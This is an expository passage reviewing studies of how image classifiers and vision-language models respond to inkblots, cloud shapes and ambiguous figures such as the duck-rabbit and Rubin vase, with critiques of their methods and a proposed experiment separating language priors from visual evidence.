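In Wang and colleagues' paper, the phrase "like a bat or moth" comes from a prompt for generating a blot, not from a model's description of one. The researchers asked the image generator for contours that gently suggested a large winged creature, and other prompts asked for hints of a ceremonial mask, a beetle or a pelvis. The paper does not list the answers that models later gave. If a model did answer "bat", it might have recognised what the generator had tried to draw. Although the blots are new, they were designed to suggest particular things, so a count of bats and masks in the answers would partly measure the prompts.

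*GenPT* is also a poor source on what models report by default, because it was designed to assess simulated personalities. The models played anime characters or people with mental health problems, and they described all ten blots in one dialogue, where they could see their earlier answers. One score rewards "popular" answers, those that many people give to a card, but no sample of people had described these new blots.

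A demonstration by the group CivAI uses randomly generated blots, so nobody designed them to look like bats. But the prompt, quoted in CivAI's *Giving AI the Rorschach Test*, introduces the picture as a Rorschach painting and asks for a specific and plausible interpretation. This indicates the kind of answer people give and leaves the model little room to report that it can't make anything out. CivAI mentions a samurai warrior, a scowling face and a spaceship as possible answers, but gives no counts. It remains unknown whether models that answer freely still name bats, moths and masks when the blots are truly random.

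### Animals in clouds

*Diamonds in the Sky* tested machines and people on clouds, which avoid the problem of famous cards. A program picked out the five largest clouds in each of 50 photographs. Neither CLIP nor OneFormer, a program that finds and outlines objects, detected any animals in these 250 unaltered clouds. OneFormer can leave a region without an animal label, so its result is a failure to report what people see. CLIP's result depends on the phrases it had to choose from, which the paper doesn't list. If "a cloud" was one of them, CLIP gave the correct answer.

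The researchers then tried to bring the animals out with a diffusion model, the kind of image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step under the direction of a phrase:

1. For each cloud and each of nine animals, the program adds noise to the picture. The diffusion model predicts that noise twice, once for a phrase such as "a horse" and once for "a cloud".
2. The difference between the predictions indicates which changes would make the cloud more like a horse. The program makes those changes inside the cloud's outline only, and repeats this over 200 steps.
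3. OneFormer must recognise the animal in the result, and the animal must fill at least half of the cloud.
4. The program blends the result with the original photograph and looks for the least altered blend in which OneFormer still recognises the animal. It keeps this blend if it is similar enough to the original.

The idea is that a cloud that already looks like a horse needs little alteration to become one. OneFormer recognised the animal in 270 of the 2,250 altered pictures. Sixty pictures, made from 23 clouds, passed every test.

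To check these predictions, the researchers collected 304 responses from people, who looked at a cloud and ticked any of the nine animals they could see in it. Participants then watched a short video of the cloud turning into the predicted animal and back, and answered again about the original cloud. For clouds without a prediction, they watched an arbitrary video.

| | Predicted animals | Other animals |
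|---|---|---|
| Seen before the video | 49 of 456 (10.7%) | 129 of 2,280 (5.7%) |
| Seen after the video | 138 of 456 (30.3%) | 111 of 2,280 (4.9%) |

Before the video, people were nearly twice as likely to see an animal if the program had predicted it. The predictions thus contain some information about human pareidolia, though less than the paper suggests. The paper reports that the program found 28% of the animals that people saw, compared with 7% for random guessing by coin flip. But a coin flip would find about half of them, though many of its predictions would be false. A random guesser that made as many predictions as the program would find 17%.

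People reported the predicted animals almost three times as often after the video, but the video works like a leading question. Some viewers probably learned to see the horse, and others may have ticked "horse" because they had just watched one appear. The answers people gave before the video are the better comparison for a classifier. In 54% of those responses, people saw no animal, even though they were given nine suggestions.

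### Figures with two readings

An ambiguous figure has two likely readings that are known in advance, so an experimenter can measure what shifts a model from one to the other. Panagopoulou and colleagues collected 29 such figures, including the duck-rabbit, the Necker cube and the Rubin vase, which can be seen as a vase or as two faces in profile. They tested three versions of CLIP and nine generative models. They measured the probability that each generative model gave to each reading as its answer, and separately asked it for a free description.

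Most models strongly preferred one reading. On average they favored two faces over the vase, the duck over the rabbit, and a cube seen from above. The ImageNet classifiers in the duck-rabbit study leaned towards rabbit, but on a different set of pictures. Most descriptions mentioned only one reading, although the models were free to write that the picture could be either.

Several results suggest that these preferences come partly from the language model. Tinting a picture or changing its brightness made little difference to most models. Most had much the same preferences even at the maximum setting, when the picture was a single flat colour with no duck or rabbit to see. Versions of the model BLIP-2 trained on the same captioned pictures but containing different language models had almost opposite preferences for some figures. Rotation had more effect than colour, so the picture still mattered.

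The wording of the question also affected the answers, but less uniformly than the paper's conclusion implies. Across seven wordings, the answers changed little on average but a great deal in some models, mainly the BLIP family and two versions of CLIP. The CLIP results are suspicious because the two versions behaved identically despite being trained on different image collections. Separately trained networks almost never do that, so a software error seems more likely than the paper's explanation that they share a design.

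Replacing the names of the readings with synonyms usually had a mild effect. The exception was a figure that shows either a grimacing face or a beggar. When the researchers replaced "beggar" with "panhandler", the models shifted strongly towards the face. Panagopoulou and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the word. One way to correct for rarity is to divide each phrase's probability by its probability without the picture, as in this invented example:

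| Phrase | With the picture | Without the picture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a face" | 2% | 1% | 2 |
| "a panhandler" | 0.01% | 0.001% | 10 |

The model would answer "a face", although the picture raised the probability of "a panhandler" much more. Taking the ratio removes the language prior and leaves the term for how well the picture fits the description.

The models' preferences matched people's only loosely. Takashima and colleagues had earlier shown 70 people eight versions of the Rubin vase. The participants favored the faces in two versions where the profiles had different surfaces, and the vase in two where the faces formed a continuous background. The models favored the faces in the first two versions and in two others with matching profiles, and they never favored the vase. For most of the other figures, the models were compared with only three people.

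### Word habits in place of a label list

Free language removes one part of the label prior, the uneven granularity of the ImageNet list, because a generative model can write "some kind of winged creature" or decline to name anything.

The other parts have close counterparts. Common phrases start with an advantage over rare ones. Some models also have defaults, as shown by the preferences that remained on flat colour. The question also influences the answer, as it did in Chen and colleagues' test of illusory faces, whereas a classifier isn't given a question. On this evidence, free language mostly replaces the label prior with habits learned from captions and other text, which the wording of the question can strengthen or weaken. The evidence comes mainly from models released between 2021 and early 2025, and larger or newer models may rely more on the picture.

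An experimenter could measure these habits directly with a few hundred randomly generated ink blots, showing each in a fresh conversation so that no answer could influence the next. Half of the conversations would open with "Describe this picture" and half with "What might this be?", and all would give the model explicit permission to answer "nothing in particular". The experimenter would then repeat both questions with a blank card, and again with no picture but a request to guess what an ink blot might show.

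If the model answered "bat" as often for the blank card as for the blots, "bat" would be its default answer. If "bat" was common only after "What might this be?", the question would be prompting it. An answer that appeared for some blots under both questions, but rarely without a blot, would be a better candidate for a pareidolia-like label. The experimenter could then scramble those blots to find out which part of the shape the answer depended on.
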